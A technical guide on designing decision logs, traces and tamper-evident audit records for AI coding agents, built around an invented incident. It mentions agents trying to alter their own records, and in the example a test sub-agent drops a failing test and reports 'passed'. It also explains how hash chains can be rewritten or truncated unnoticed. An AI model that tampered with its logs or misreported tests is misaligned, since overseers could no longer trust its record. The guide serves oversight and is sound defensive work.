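A trace viewer displays a run as a tree or timeline and can reveal things that no log entry mentions. *Agent ATO* (2026) compares two attempts by a coding agent to fix the same bug. Only one of the timelines shows tests after the edits. A decision log could easily omit this difference, because an agent that never runs a test has no decision to record unless the harness prompts it for one. *Atlas* (2026) adds that a purely sequential log makes it hard to compare distant entries or recover directions that the agent abandoned.

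Teams can also put the reasons inside the trace. The conference slides *Observability for Agentic AI* recommend one span for each decision, with the reasoning and rejected alternatives attached. This keeps everything in one place, but many tracing systems store only a sample of runs to save money, so the run a reader needs may be missing. Decision spans therefore need to be exempt from sampling or copied to the text log.

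An event journal can show exactly what information the agent had. It stores every change as an event, and a program rebuilds the state by applying the events in order:

```
state after event n = apply(event n, state after event n − 1)
```

Replaying the journal and stopping just before dec-31f8 would reproduce the ticket text, the file and the instructions that the model received. Akka, which sells such a journal, claims in *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?* that this recovers even details nobody thought to log. The claim holds only for changes that the journal records. If someone edited the production database without going through the journal, a replay wouldn't include the edit.

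A model may answer the same prompt differently the second time, which makes it hard to replay a run. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) handles this by saving each model reply with a hash of the request. During a replay, the software looks up the saved reply instead of calling the model again. The replay therefore reproduces what happened, but doesn't show whether the same thing would happen again.

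For that, Nakajima's system can fork a run by copying its events up to a chosen point and continuing from there with something changed. In a run of 200 steps with a change at step 150, the first 149 steps need no new model calls. The payments-platform team could fork the OPS-412 run just before the choice, remove the comment about two seconds, and generate 30 new outputs with the tools disconnected. If most of them still proposed five seconds, the comment probably wasn't the cause. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) likewise treats past patterns as signs of a plausible cause and controlled reruns as a direct test of it. A text log isn't enough to run this test. The team also needs access to the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

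Journals take more work to build. Nakajima's demonstration, which researches three companies, produces 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Few people would read all those events, so a decision log is still useful as a guide.

A model can also write a summary after the run. This works on old runs that nobody prepared for, and the summary can cover questions that the log's designers never considered. hazbeen's *Experiments on agent decision observability* describes a prototype that looks back about every six events, asks a model whether a decision occurred, and groups the relevant records under a short description. It needs extra model calls, and its developer hasn't tested it on conversations of more than 1,000 records. Any reason in such a summary is a new inference about old events, so the summary should have its own date and be kept out of the `stated_grounds` field.

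### Whether decision logs speed up diagnosis

No published experiment appears to have measured how long people take to diagnose a fault with and without a written decision log. The closest studies tested displays and summaries.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, gave 20 people multiple-choice questions about ten excerpts from real coding sessions. Each person answered five using an interactive trace display and five using the coding agent's normal terminal output. They averaged 44.0 seconds per question and got 95 percent right with the display, compared with 99.7 seconds and 76 percent with the terminal output. In separate interviews, 12 experienced users said they valued information about an agent's steps but doubted summaries written by the agent, which often described actions without evidence. Readers would have the same doubts about a decision log if its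 entries didn't link to the action record.

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries written by a model. Twelve developers had 20 minutes to find what had gone wrong in a failed run by a group of agents. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with layered summaries that led down to the logs, and 2.25 with a chronological log. They also agreed more often. All three people who examined a case found 58 percent of its failures with the summaries, compared with 20 percent with the log. Some of that agreement could come from reading the same summary, whether or not it was right.

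Both groups tested their own systems on small numbers of people, and neither compared them with short entries written at the time of each choice. The studies still suggest that structure helps and that a long chronological log works poorly for diagnosis.

*AI-Native Logging* (Pan, 2026) describes a support agent that invented troubleshooting steps for 12 percent of tickets while its error rates looked normal. Engineers found the cause "in minutes" once they had recorded more about each decision. This is an anecdote with no comparison, and the useful information was numerical. The documents retrieved for the agent matched the questions poorly, but the model's stated confidence was 0.91, and a written reason might have sounded just as confident.

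### Which choices deserve an entry

A decision log with an entry for every step would recreate the transcript. Stackwell, a practitioner's blog, suggests logging the points where the system could have acted differently, such as an approval, an escalation, a decision to retry or stop, or the choice of a risky tool. Hernández advises against logging trivial changes that anyone can understand from the edited lines.

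Release-helper made four tool calls for OPS-412, but only two need an entry in the decision log. The edit needs one because it set a value that nobody had specified, and the deployment needs one because it affected customers. Reading the ticket and running the usual tests can stay in the action record. If release-helper had skipped the tests, that would deserve an entry too.

The harness should create log entries by rule, based on the tool and the target. If the model's output determines what to log, a choice that the model treats as routine will leave no entry, even if it matters a great deal to customers. The harness can also limit the stated reasons to perhaps 300 characters. Osmani warns that an AI may produce verbose summaries instead of useful explanations, and people soon stop reading a log that repeats the ticket in every entry.

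Refusals are easy to lose because nothing happens afterwards. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), a controlling agent receives proposals from other agents and logs every one that it declines, with the condition that the proposal would have broken. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) similarly gives the decisions of safety checks their own spans. If the gate had blocked a first attempt to deploy the timeout, the log should have contained something like this:

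```
14:09:40  Refused: deploy payments to production for OPS-412.
          Policy 17, rule 9: no approval on record. Result: nothing deployed.
```

If this entry were logged two minutes before a successful deployment, a reviewer would want to know what changed in between. People's refusals also belong in the log, because if a colleague rejected the five-second value and someone else later approved it, both answers would matter.

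Reasons written afterward are harder to spot because they often read better than the originals. In Hernández's sample instructions, the agent writes its entry once a change is complete. That entry can help the next engineer understand the code, but it can't have influenced the change. For release-helper, the harness can block a call until its entry exists. Anyone who adds an explanation later should put it on a new line, with their own ID and the current time.

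These rules don't prevent a model from filling the fields with stock phrases. Osmani advises reviewing the log regularly. A team could take ten entries each month, open the inputs they cite and check whether the stated grounds match those inputs. If "improves reliability" appears in seven of the ten, the instructions for that field need rewriting.

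## Storing the record safely and lawfully

The log entry about the five-second timeout is good evidence only if it still contains what the harness wrote at 14:03:24. So the first rule of storage is that an agent must not be able to alter its own record. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that some agents do try to alter their records, though it saw no effect on the logs its graders and monitors relied on.

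### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The harness should send each log entry to a service on another machine that accepts new entries and offers no way to change old ones. Only the harness needs a credential for that service. Writing the log to a separate file isn't enough, because if release-helper had a shell tool that ran under the harness's own account, a single command could delete the file.

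An agent can also affect its record indirectly. Release-helper edits and deploys payments configuration, so if the logging settings were in the same repository, an ordinary commit could turn logging off. Those settings belong in a repository that release-helper can't change.

An agent's memory file can't serve as its record, because the agent must be able to edit that file. In a scan of the AI assistant OpenClaw, Nian and colleagues found an add-on with instructions for the agent to edit a file that influences its later sessions. The harness should log every change to such a file, with the old and new text.

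People's access to the record needs limits too. The payments-platform team might not want others to see some entries about its agent, so another team, such as security, should control deletion.

When the log service is down, the harness can keep using read-only tools and save their log entries locally until the service returns, but it should block any call with an outside effect. This could delay an urgent fix, so an engineer needs a way to deploy by hand through payments-ci, which keeps its own log.

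### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Level | How it works | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | An ordinary file or database table | Anyone with write access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1, append-only | The storage refuses to delete or reorder entries | An administrator who can lift the restriction may leave no sign of a change |
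| 2, hash-chained | Each entry includes a hash of the one before | Someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate the hashes |
| 3, signed | The log service signs entries or batches with a secret key, and outsiders can check the signatures | Someone with the key can sign false entries |

Only two of the surveyed approaches offer tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes one of them, which comes with a small open-source Python library. Its standard events cover the life of a model, such as the start of training or a deployment, so a team would have to define its own events for an agent's tool calls.

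Levels 2 and 3 reveal changes but don't prevent them. Anyone who can delete a signed file can still destroy the evidence, so the team needs append-only storage as well.

Signing records seems to add little delay. The Aegis gate signs and chains its records, and Nian and colleagues say its delay of a few milliseconds includes this work. However, their list of timed steps doesn't mention signing, so a team should measure that separately.

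### A chain of three entries

In the library that Ojewale and colleagues built, the software calculates each entry's hash from its content and the previous hash:

```
hash of entry n = SHA-256(content of entry n + hash of entry n − 1)
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the word "GENESIS". Three entries from the OPS-412 run could look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of the full 64 characters:

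```
entry  time      content                              previous   hash
1      14:03:25  edit_file, timeout 30 s to 5 s       GENESIS    a41f
2      14:05:02  run_tests, payments, passed          a41f       7be0
3      14:11:47  deploy, approval: none recorded      7be0       c95d
```

To check the chain, a program recalculates every hash from the top and compares it with the stored value. The library's verifier reports how many entries it checked and where it found the first mismatch. Suppose somebody wants the record to show a less drastic change, from 30 seconds to 15:

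| What the person does | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Edits entry 1 only | Entry 1 now gives 1d83, but the stored hash is a41f |
| Also replaces entry 1's hash with 1d83 | Entry 2 still names a41f as the previous hash |
| Also recalculates the hashes of entries 2 and 3 | No mismatch, but the last hash is now e207 instead of c95d |

The third attempt succeeds unless someone has kept a copy of c95d elsewhere. Signing each entry would also expose it, because the person can recalculate a hash but can't sign the new entries without the key.

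Deleting the newest entries is easier still. If someone deletes entry 3, the record of the deployment, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and their signatures don't reveal the deletion. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but for the newest entries this is true only if the auditor knows what the last hash should be.

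They suggest strengthening a log by anchoring it to an outside timestamping service, which would solve this problem. A simpler version is for the log service to send its latest hash and the number of entries to the security team every ten minutes. If it sent them at 14:20, nobody could later remove the record of the 14:11 deployment without leaving a mismatch. Someone could still delete entries written since the last copy without being detected.

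### What a valid chain leaves open

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If release-helper had deployed twice and the harness had recorded only one deployment, the hashes would all still match. Numbering the entries consecutively helps if one gets lost on its way to the log service, because a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an entry is missing. But the team can find an event the harness never logged only by comparing the harness's record with another system's, such as the list of deployments in payments-ci.

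Chaining also preserves false entries, such as those a faulty harness would create if it wrote "approved" beside every deployment. Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail shows the order of events but not that one caused another. A perfect chain for OPS-412 would show that the shorter timeout came before the double charges, but an engineer would still have to find out whether it caused them.

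### Audit events and debugging data

Engineers often want far more detail than investigators do, but for a shorter time, so the team should keep two streams of data with different rules.

The harness keeps the entire audit stream, which contains requests, approvals, refusals, decision entries, permission changes, and tool calls with their results. The debugging stream contains timings, token counts, messages from software libraries, and full copies of what the model received. Much of this is useful only while someone is working on a fault, so the team can delete most of it after a few weeks.

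The transcript fits neither stream well because it is large and may contain personal data. Without it, though, nobody can check what was in the model's input when it generated the five-second proposal. A reasonable compromise is to keep the transcript of every run that had an outside effect, in a store with stricter access. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the main log holds hashes and redacted summaries that point to more detailed internal logs.

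Sampling saves money, but a tracing system that keeps a random 1 percent of traces will probably discard the trace of any one harmful run. For an investigator working on OPS-412, there would be a 99 percent chance that the trace was missing.

Sampling works better for faults that happen often. If *n* runs have the same fault, the chance of keeping at least one of them is:

```
1 − 0.99^n

n = 1       1%
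n = 20     18%
n = 299    95%
```

That is fine for finding out why an agent is generally slow, but it doesn't help a customer who was charged twice and wants to know about one particular deployment.

The problem gets worse when several systems sample independently. If the harness, payments-ci and the production platform each kept a random 1 percent of runs, only one run in a million would have records in all three. One system should make the choice and pass it to the others, which is the purpose of the last bit in the `traceparent` header.

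Keeping every trace that contains an error would have missed this case, because every step of the OPS-412 run ended in "ok" or "passed". The double charges came to light the next morning. Keeping all debugging data for two weeks before sampling it is safer, because it gives people time to notice that something went wrong.

### How much space the record needs

Suppose an average log line takes 400 bytes, a run produces 200 lines, and the company's agents complete 5,000 runs a day:

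```
400 bytes × 200 lines × 5,000 runs    = 400,000,000 bytes, or 400 MB a day
400 MB × 365 days                     = 146,000 MB, or 146 GB a year
```

A year of these entries would fit on an ordinary laptop. The JSON entry for the timeout decision takes more than 500 bytes without hashes, but even at an average of 800 bytes a line, the total would be 292 GB. Backups and search indexes would add to that.

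Model input needs much more space than the log lines. A harness sends the whole context again with every model call, so a run with 100 calls and an average context of 200 kilobytes sends 20 megabytes. At 5,000 runs a day, saving every copy would take 100 GB a day, or 250 times as much as the log lines. But most of each context repeats the previous one. If the context grows steadily to 400 kilobytes and the harness saves each new piece only once, the same runs need about 2 GB a day.

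Searching and checking the records may be harder than storing them. The example produces a million lines a day, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that people will need software to summarise that many records and pick out anomalies. The team can start a new file each day, using the last hash of the previous file as its first link. An auditor who needs only the records for 15 September can then check one file, as long as someone has kept the hashes at both ends.

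### Removing secrets before writing

Once a password is written to an append-only log, nobody can remove it, and backups and search indexes may copy it within minutes. The harness therefore has to remove secrets from each entry before sending it to the log service.

It can do this in three steps:

1. List the fields that each kind of entry may contain, and drop everything else. This prevents a tool's new version from adding a field full of customer data without anyone noticing.
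2. Search the remaining text for the exact credentials that the harness holds, since it knows what they look like.
3. Search for patterns such as card numbers and private keys. A pattern will miss some secrets, especially if a tool has encoded them or split them across two lines.

The harness should replace each secret with a label such as "[removed: access token]", so that a reader knows something was there. If a secret reaches the log anyway, the owner has to cancel and replace it. Deleting the log line isn't enough, because someone may already have copied the secret.

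Removing too much from the record destroys evidence. If the harness stripped out every user ID, nobody could check whether a member of payments-platform had approved the deployment, so IDs such as usr-2087 should stay.

Logging a reference to customer data is usually better than logging a copy. If an agent reads a customer's account before issuing a refund, the log can record "customer 81204, version 7", and an investigator with permission can look up the rest. The version matters because the account may have changed since the agent read it.

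References can also work between companies. Ojewale and colleagues propose a signed pointer containing a log's location, an entry's ID and a few harmless fields. An auditor could use it to confirm that a supplier's record existed and matched, without the supplier handing over its data.

### Why a hash can still identify someone

Replacing a personal detail with its SHA-256 hash doesn't protect it if the possible values are few enough to guess. Nobody can reverse the hash, but anyone can hash a list of guesses and look for a match. The user IDs in this company have four digits, so there are only 10,000 of them, and a person who found the hash of "usr-2087" in a log could hash every possible ID in less than a second. The same method works on email addresses if the person has a staff list, and on dates of birth, because a century contains only about 36,500 days.

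A keyed hash, which also takes a secret key as input, makes people harder to identify by preventing outsiders from testing guesses. The data still isn't anonymous, because anyone with the key can test guesses, and the same person always gets the same value, which lets a reader link all of Maria's requests without knowing her name.

Hashes are useful for a different purpose, which is to let the company delete personal data without breaking the chain. Suppose an agent handled a customer's complaint:

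```
in the chained log      content_ref    note-7719
                        content_hash   5ac8

in a separate store     note-7719      random value + text of the complaint
```

The harness calculates the hash 5ac8 from the random value and the complaint's text, so an auditor can use it to confirm that nobody has edited the complaint. If the company later deletes note-7719, including the random value and any copies, the chain stays valid and nobody can test guesses about the text against the remaining hash. Nian and colleagues mention this general approach as plausible but say their paper doesn't establish which privacy methods leave enough detail for an audit.

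### Who may read what

Permission to read an agent's output should not include permission to read its log. The log may contain customers' details from several systems, and anyone who can open it bypasses the access rules of all of them.

| Reader | Audit events | Debugging data | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-helper | No | No | Its current context only |
| Payments-platform engineers | Release-helper's runs | Release-helper's runs | For a named incident |
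| Build-systems engineers | Runs that called payments-ci | No | No |
| Security investigators | All | All | For a named incident |
| Line managers | No | No | No |

Ojewale and colleagues say that the existence of logs shouldn't legitimise surveillance of workers, and that access to logs should be legitimate, proportionate and auditable. Each lookup should therefore create a log entry with the reader's ID and the incident number. A company that exports part of the log for a regulator should record that too.

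### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has three articles on logs, all of which apply only to what the Act calls high-risk systems. *Article 12* requires such a system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring both by the provider after the system is on the market and by the organisation that uses it.

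Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. Deployers, who use a system under their own authority, must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use could be both a provider and a deployer. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law must keep the logs with the documents they already hold under that law.

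Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* states that the Act doesn't require specific fields, which is true of most high-risk systems. However, Article 12 sets a minimum for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. None of the three articles mentions hash chains or signatures. Help Net Security argues for them because a regulator may ask months later for proof that nobody modified the log, which ordinary logging can't provide.

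High-risk systems fall into two main groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, which according to National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. Changing a retry timeout doesn't obviously belong in either group, so the logging duties probably don't apply to release-helper. They would more likely apply to an agent that assessed customers' credit for the same company. A lawyer should confirm the classification of both agents.

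In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain all three articles on logs. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the new law clarifies an existing grace period, so a company with a system already in use should check whether it qualifies.

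### How long to keep it

The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, in particular the law on personal data, provides otherwise. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) broadly allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive audit records can conflict with the GDPR's principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary, but they offer no worked-out solution.

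"We might need it one day" is a weak purpose for keeping every transcript forever. "Customers can dispute a charge for 13 months, and we need to show which change was live" is a much better one, because it explains both the data and the period. The team should write down a purpose like this for each kind of data. For release-helper, the result might be:

| Data | Kept for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
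| Audit events | 2 years | Late complaints and yearly audits |
| Transcripts of runs with outside effects | 6 months | Investigating what the model had read |
| Other transcripts | 2 weeks | Fixing faults |
| Debugging data | All for 2 weeks, then 1 percent for 3 months | Fixing faults and following trends |

These periods are examples, and a lawyer may shorten or lengthen them. The two-week periods might be too short if the system were high-risk. The Act refers to the logs that a system generates automatically and doesn't distinguish audit events from debugging data, so the six-month minimum may apply to debugging data too.

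Deletion should stop for the affected runs as soon as someone opens an investigation. Otherwise the evidence about OPS-412 could expire while people are still arguing over it. For each scheduled deletion, the log service should record the date, the range of entries and the rule. Ojewale and colleagues want the audit trail to include the retention policy itself. With the policy and the deletion record, a reader can tell that a missing transcript expired and wasn't removed to hide something.

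### The standards on AI logging

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to describe common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. National bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists the next stage, a final draft, and describes the document as designed for use with a risk management system.

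It is unclear whether ISO has published the finished standard. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests a 2026 edition, but still labels the European version a final draft. A team should check ISO's catalogue before citing the standard in a contract.

Europe is also preparing a separate standard for AI logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and has a listed publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The listing connects it to the AI Act but marks it "Not Harmonized", so companies that follow it can't yet presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers, as they generally could with a harmonised standard.

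## Testing the record by reconstructing an incident

An investigator with the stored records should be able to work out what happened to OPS-412 without asking Maria Ochoa or anyone else. The search below starts on the morning of 16 September 2026 with a single complaint that a customer paid 49 euros twice for order 30418.

### From the double charge to the change

The investigator first looks up the order in two logs, one from the company's payments program and one from the payment service that it calls:

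```
search            order 30418

payments          19:42:06  attempt 1  key k-7d02  build-5521  no answer after 5 s
payments          19:42:11  attempt 2  key k-91be  build-5521  accepted after 3 s
payment service   19:42:13  k-7d02     charged 49.00
payment service   19:42:14  k-91be     charged 49.00
```

The payment service took seven seconds to complete the first charge. The payments program timed out after five and sent the charge again with a new idempotency key, so the service could not recognise the repeat. With the old 30-second timeout, the program would have received the response and not sent the charge again.

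Both attempts carry the build number, which leads to the change:

```
deployment   search: payments-ci, build-5521
             found:  dep-907  14:11:47  payments, production
                     user=usr-2087  actor=agt-31  run-7c1e

commit       search: git blame, deployed version, config/payments.yaml, line 18
             found:  3e8f41c  retry_timeout_seconds: 5

run          search: trailers of 3e8f41c
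             found:  Run-ID: run-7c1e

tool call    search: harness, run-7c1e, config/payments.yaml
             found:  14:03:25  call-a2  edit_file  30 to 5  ok

decision     search: decision log, call-a2
             found:  14:03:24  dec-31f8  Cut the payments retry timeout from 30 s to 5 s
```

Two other commits went out in dep-907. One reworded a receipt and the other changed a dashboard, so neither could have repeated a charge.

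The decision entry cites a comment that gives two seconds as the usual response time. The payment service's log shows evening responses of four to eight seconds, so the comment was out of date. That explains the choice of five seconds, but the payments tests should still have caught the problem, and the action record lists them as passed. Release-helper had handed the tests to its sub-agent, test-runner. The investigator therefore looks for runs that release-helper's instance started:

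```
search     harness, parent_instance_id = ins-5d20

14:03:31   run-b3f9  test-runner started
14:03:33   call-b1   run_tests, all payments tests
                     1 of 214 failed: slow_service_charges_once
14:04:19   dec-31fb  Retry with a narrower scope. Stated grounds: the failure
                     looks like a slow test server.
14:04:20   call-b2   run_tests, payments configuration only
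                     38 of 38 passed
15 Sept, 14:05:02    run-b3f9 ended; answer to release-helper: "passed"
```

The failed test imitates a payment service that takes eight seconds to answer, and checks that a customer pays only once. It found the fault about six hours before the customer did. Test-runner then ran a smaller set of tests that left out this test, and release-helper received only the word "passed". The decision entry for the deployment gives "payments tests passed" as the reason.

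Three more searches identify the people:

```
requester    search: harness, req-90ce
             found:  usr-2087, "Resolve OPS-412 by shortening the retry timeout"

approver     search: gate, run-7c1e; reviews of pull request 1873
             found:  approval: none recorded; no reviews

owner        search: agent register, agt-31, on 2026-09-15
             found:  payments-platform, usr-1140
```

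The directory lists usr-2087 as Maria. The search for an approver finds no name, so the payments-platform team is accountable for the gate.

### More than one cause

The shorter timeout caused the program to resend charges, and the narrower test hid the result. A third cause came earlier, when someone wrote the payments program to create a new key for every attempt. This did little harm while the timeout was 30 seconds.

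Researchers disagree on how to assign blame in a case like this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the first upstream failure that the trace can support, which here would be the choice of five seconds. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and didn't, they attribute the failure to that component. They would therefore blame test-runner's second test rather than the edit, or perhaps the gate, since an approver might still have stopped the deployment.

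*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can have several plausible causes, and that attribution should identify a set of steps with a reason for each. This approach suits OPS-412 best because each cause needs a different repair. The payments program should reuse its key, test-runner should report every failed test, and the gate should refuse a deployment without an approval.

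The investigator can check the explanation by running the test `slow_service_charges_once` on the deployed code with a timeout of 5 seconds and then 30. It should fail at 5 seconds and pass at 30. A person should also take responsibility for the finding, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends, because automated methods often identify the wrong step as the cause.

### Removing one field at a time

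The OPS-412 search worked partly because the records overlap. To find out which fields the search depends on, the team can copy the records, delete one field from every copy and ask someone who doesn't know the answer to repeat the search.

| Field removed | Where the search stops | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID | At the commit. The ticket number leads to two runs by release-helper, and only their times separate them | Linking the edit to Maria's follow-up question |
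| Parent ID | It reaches the owner but misses test-runner | Concluding that the full tests passed |
| Ticket | At Maria's message, which doesn't explain why anyone wanted a shorter timeout | Assuming that the idea was Maria's |
| Owner | At agt-31 | Holding Maria answerable for the agent |

Losing the run ID would do limited damage here because the two runs were an hour apart. If five engineers had worked on the ticket at once, the times would be much less help in telling the runs apart. The ticket number is also partly recoverable because Maria happened to type it in her message.

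The missing parent ID is the most dangerous of the four because the search still seems to succeed. The investigator finds a change, a passed test, a requester and an owner, and has no obvious reason to keep looking. A separate search for OPS-412 would find test-runner's entries, because the harness copies the ticket number to sub-agents, but the investigator would have to think to run it.

A sub-agent's transcript can also mislead a reader who doesn't know what started the sub-agent. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the files that the AI assistant OpenClaw leaves on a disk. In a sub-agent's transcript, the parent agent's instructions have the role "user", just as a person's messages do. Investigators need the recorded link to the parent to see that no person wrote those instructions.

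Chen and colleagues measured the effect of missing information on a larger scale. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts labelled the component and step responsible for each failure. A language model then tried to find both, with the full trace and with parts of it removed:

| What the model could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
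| Without the task, agent settings and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Removing information reduced accuracy in finding the step more than in finding the component. The experiment removed whole groups of fields and used a model as the investigator, so it can't show how much harder the task would be for a person missing one identifier. Even with the full trace, the model found the right step less than a third of the time, which is a good reason to rehearse with the people who will investigate real incidents.

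### A rehearsal before release

The team can hold the rehearsal before release-helper gets permission to deploy. One engineer runs a trial task in a test environment, plants some faults and writes down what happened. Someone else investigates, preferably a person who will be on call for real incidents and had no part in building the agent.

A build-systems engineer must be available to search the payments-ci log. The person who runs the harness should also take part, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the operator of the agent coordination layer responsible for keeping the agents' audit trails coherent. Either the accountable person (usr-1140) or the deputy must be ready to suspend the agent.

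The investigator may use the stored logs, the repository, the approval records and the agent register, and can request transcripts in the usual way. The investigator may not question the engineer who ran the trial or ask the model to explain its actions afterwards.

The investigation should start at least a day after the trial, so that routine deletion has time to remove records. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours and can remove an entry from its list of sub-agent runs an hour after creating it. With that setting, test-runner's entry could have disappeared by 15:04, more than four hours before the customer paid twice. The sub-agent's transcript often stays on the disk, but an investigator has to know that it exists.

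Two time limits seem reasonable:

- **Two minutes** to get from a credential in use to the person behind it, through every agent in between. An incident-response guide from SC Media proposes this test, and advises starting with the acting agent and working backwards.
- **Thirty minutes** to reconstruct the rest.

To pass, the investigator has to answer the six questions for every action with an outside effect and show the line that supports each answer. The questions cover the agent, the requester, the task, the tool and its result, the stated reasons and the owner. An "unknown" means the team has a field to repair. Naming the wrong person or agent should fail the whole rehearsal, since in a real incident someone would act on that answer.

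The pass mark shouldn't require everyone to agree on one decisive step. When the experts in Chen and colleagues' study first labelled the failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The rehearsal should include any software the investigator would use to read the logs, so that the team finds problems with it before a real incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, when Hugging Face investigated its break-in, the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

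### Three faults to plant

| Fault | How to plant it | What the investigator should find |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped header | Remove `traceparent` from the deploy call | Two traces, which the run ID in the payments-ci log connects |
| Retried call | Block the first answer from payments-ci so that the harness resends the call | One tool call ID with two attempts, and a single deployment |
| Sub-agent that ends early | Stop test-runner's process during its first test | A start without a normal end, and no "passed" in release-helper's record |

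The propagation test can automatically detect a dropped header. The rehearsal checks whether a person can still finish the search without that header.

Because the call was retried, payments-ci logged two requests, and the investigator might mistakenly report two deployments. The on-call engineer could then look for a second change that never happened.

The third fault tests what the harness records when something goes wrong. The audit pattern in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* writes one entry before a call and another if the call returns an error. A killed process can't write the second entry, so the harness has to detect that the process has stopped responding and record that. A smaller problem is that the pattern's sample code sets the session ID in the first entry but leaves it at a default value in the error entry, so a reader might not be able to match the two.

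Links between records help an investigator identify missing ones, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* relies on them for this purpose. For example, if release-helper's record refers to run-b3f9 but the log has no entries for that run, the investigator knows to request its records.

### Measuring the record

A rehearsal covers one task. To judge the record more generally, a team can take a sample of actions and calculate the measures that Nian and colleagues define in the appendix to *Auditable Agents*. The team first lists the relevant actions, such as tool calls, approvals and handovers to other agents. In an invented sample of 20 actions and ten rules, the four main results are:

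| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Actions in the record ÷ all relevant actions | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 |
| Record fidelity | Average share of required fields present in each recorded action | 126 ÷ 144 = 0.875 |
| Attribution completeness | Actions with a full responsibility chain ÷ all relevant actions | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 |
| Structural policy decidability rate | Rules that the record can decide ÷ all rules | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 |

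Record fidelity is calculated by finding a fraction for each action and averaging those fractions. The team can instead add up the fields for all 18 actions and divide once by 144, but only because each action in this sample needs eight fields. If the actions needed different numbers of fields, the two methods could give different answers.

Fidelity excludes unrecorded actions, so a team could raise it by recording fewer actions. Suppose two of the 18 recorded actions had only one field each. Leaving them out would raise fidelity to 124 ÷ 128, or 0.97, but lower coverage to 0.80.

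The responsibility chain runs from whatever carried out the action back to the original requester. For the narrower test in OPS-412, it consists of test-runner, release-helper and Maria. Nian and colleagues count only the unbroken part nearest the action. If the parent ID were missing, the count would stop at test-runner, even though the harness had copied Maria's ID into the entry. A related measure, attribution chain depth, is the average length of this unbroken part. Neither measure includes the owner, so a team could score 1.0 without knowing who answers for the agent.

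Two more measures cover the phases of a run. OPS-412 had five phases: reading, editing, testing, retesting and deploying. Without test-runner's entries, an investigator would see four of them, for a lifecycle phase coverage of 0.80. The gap burden, which measures how much is missing, would be one step. Both figures are useful because a missing phase might contain one step or a thousand.

Audit detection latency is the time between a violation and the moment the record could reveal it. It can be a few seconds even if nobody checks the record until the next morning. The last two measures are the level of protection against tampering and the time needed to verify that protection.

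All these calculations need a true total, which the engineer who ran the trial knows in a rehearsal. For real work, the team needs records from outside the harness. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which separate programs record tool calls, shell commands and file changes. Another program compares these records with the agent's own account and calculates a score that the agent can't write.

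A sample of 20 is also small. A harness that lost a tenth of all actions would still have a 12 percent chance of recording all 20 (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

### Which gap to repair first

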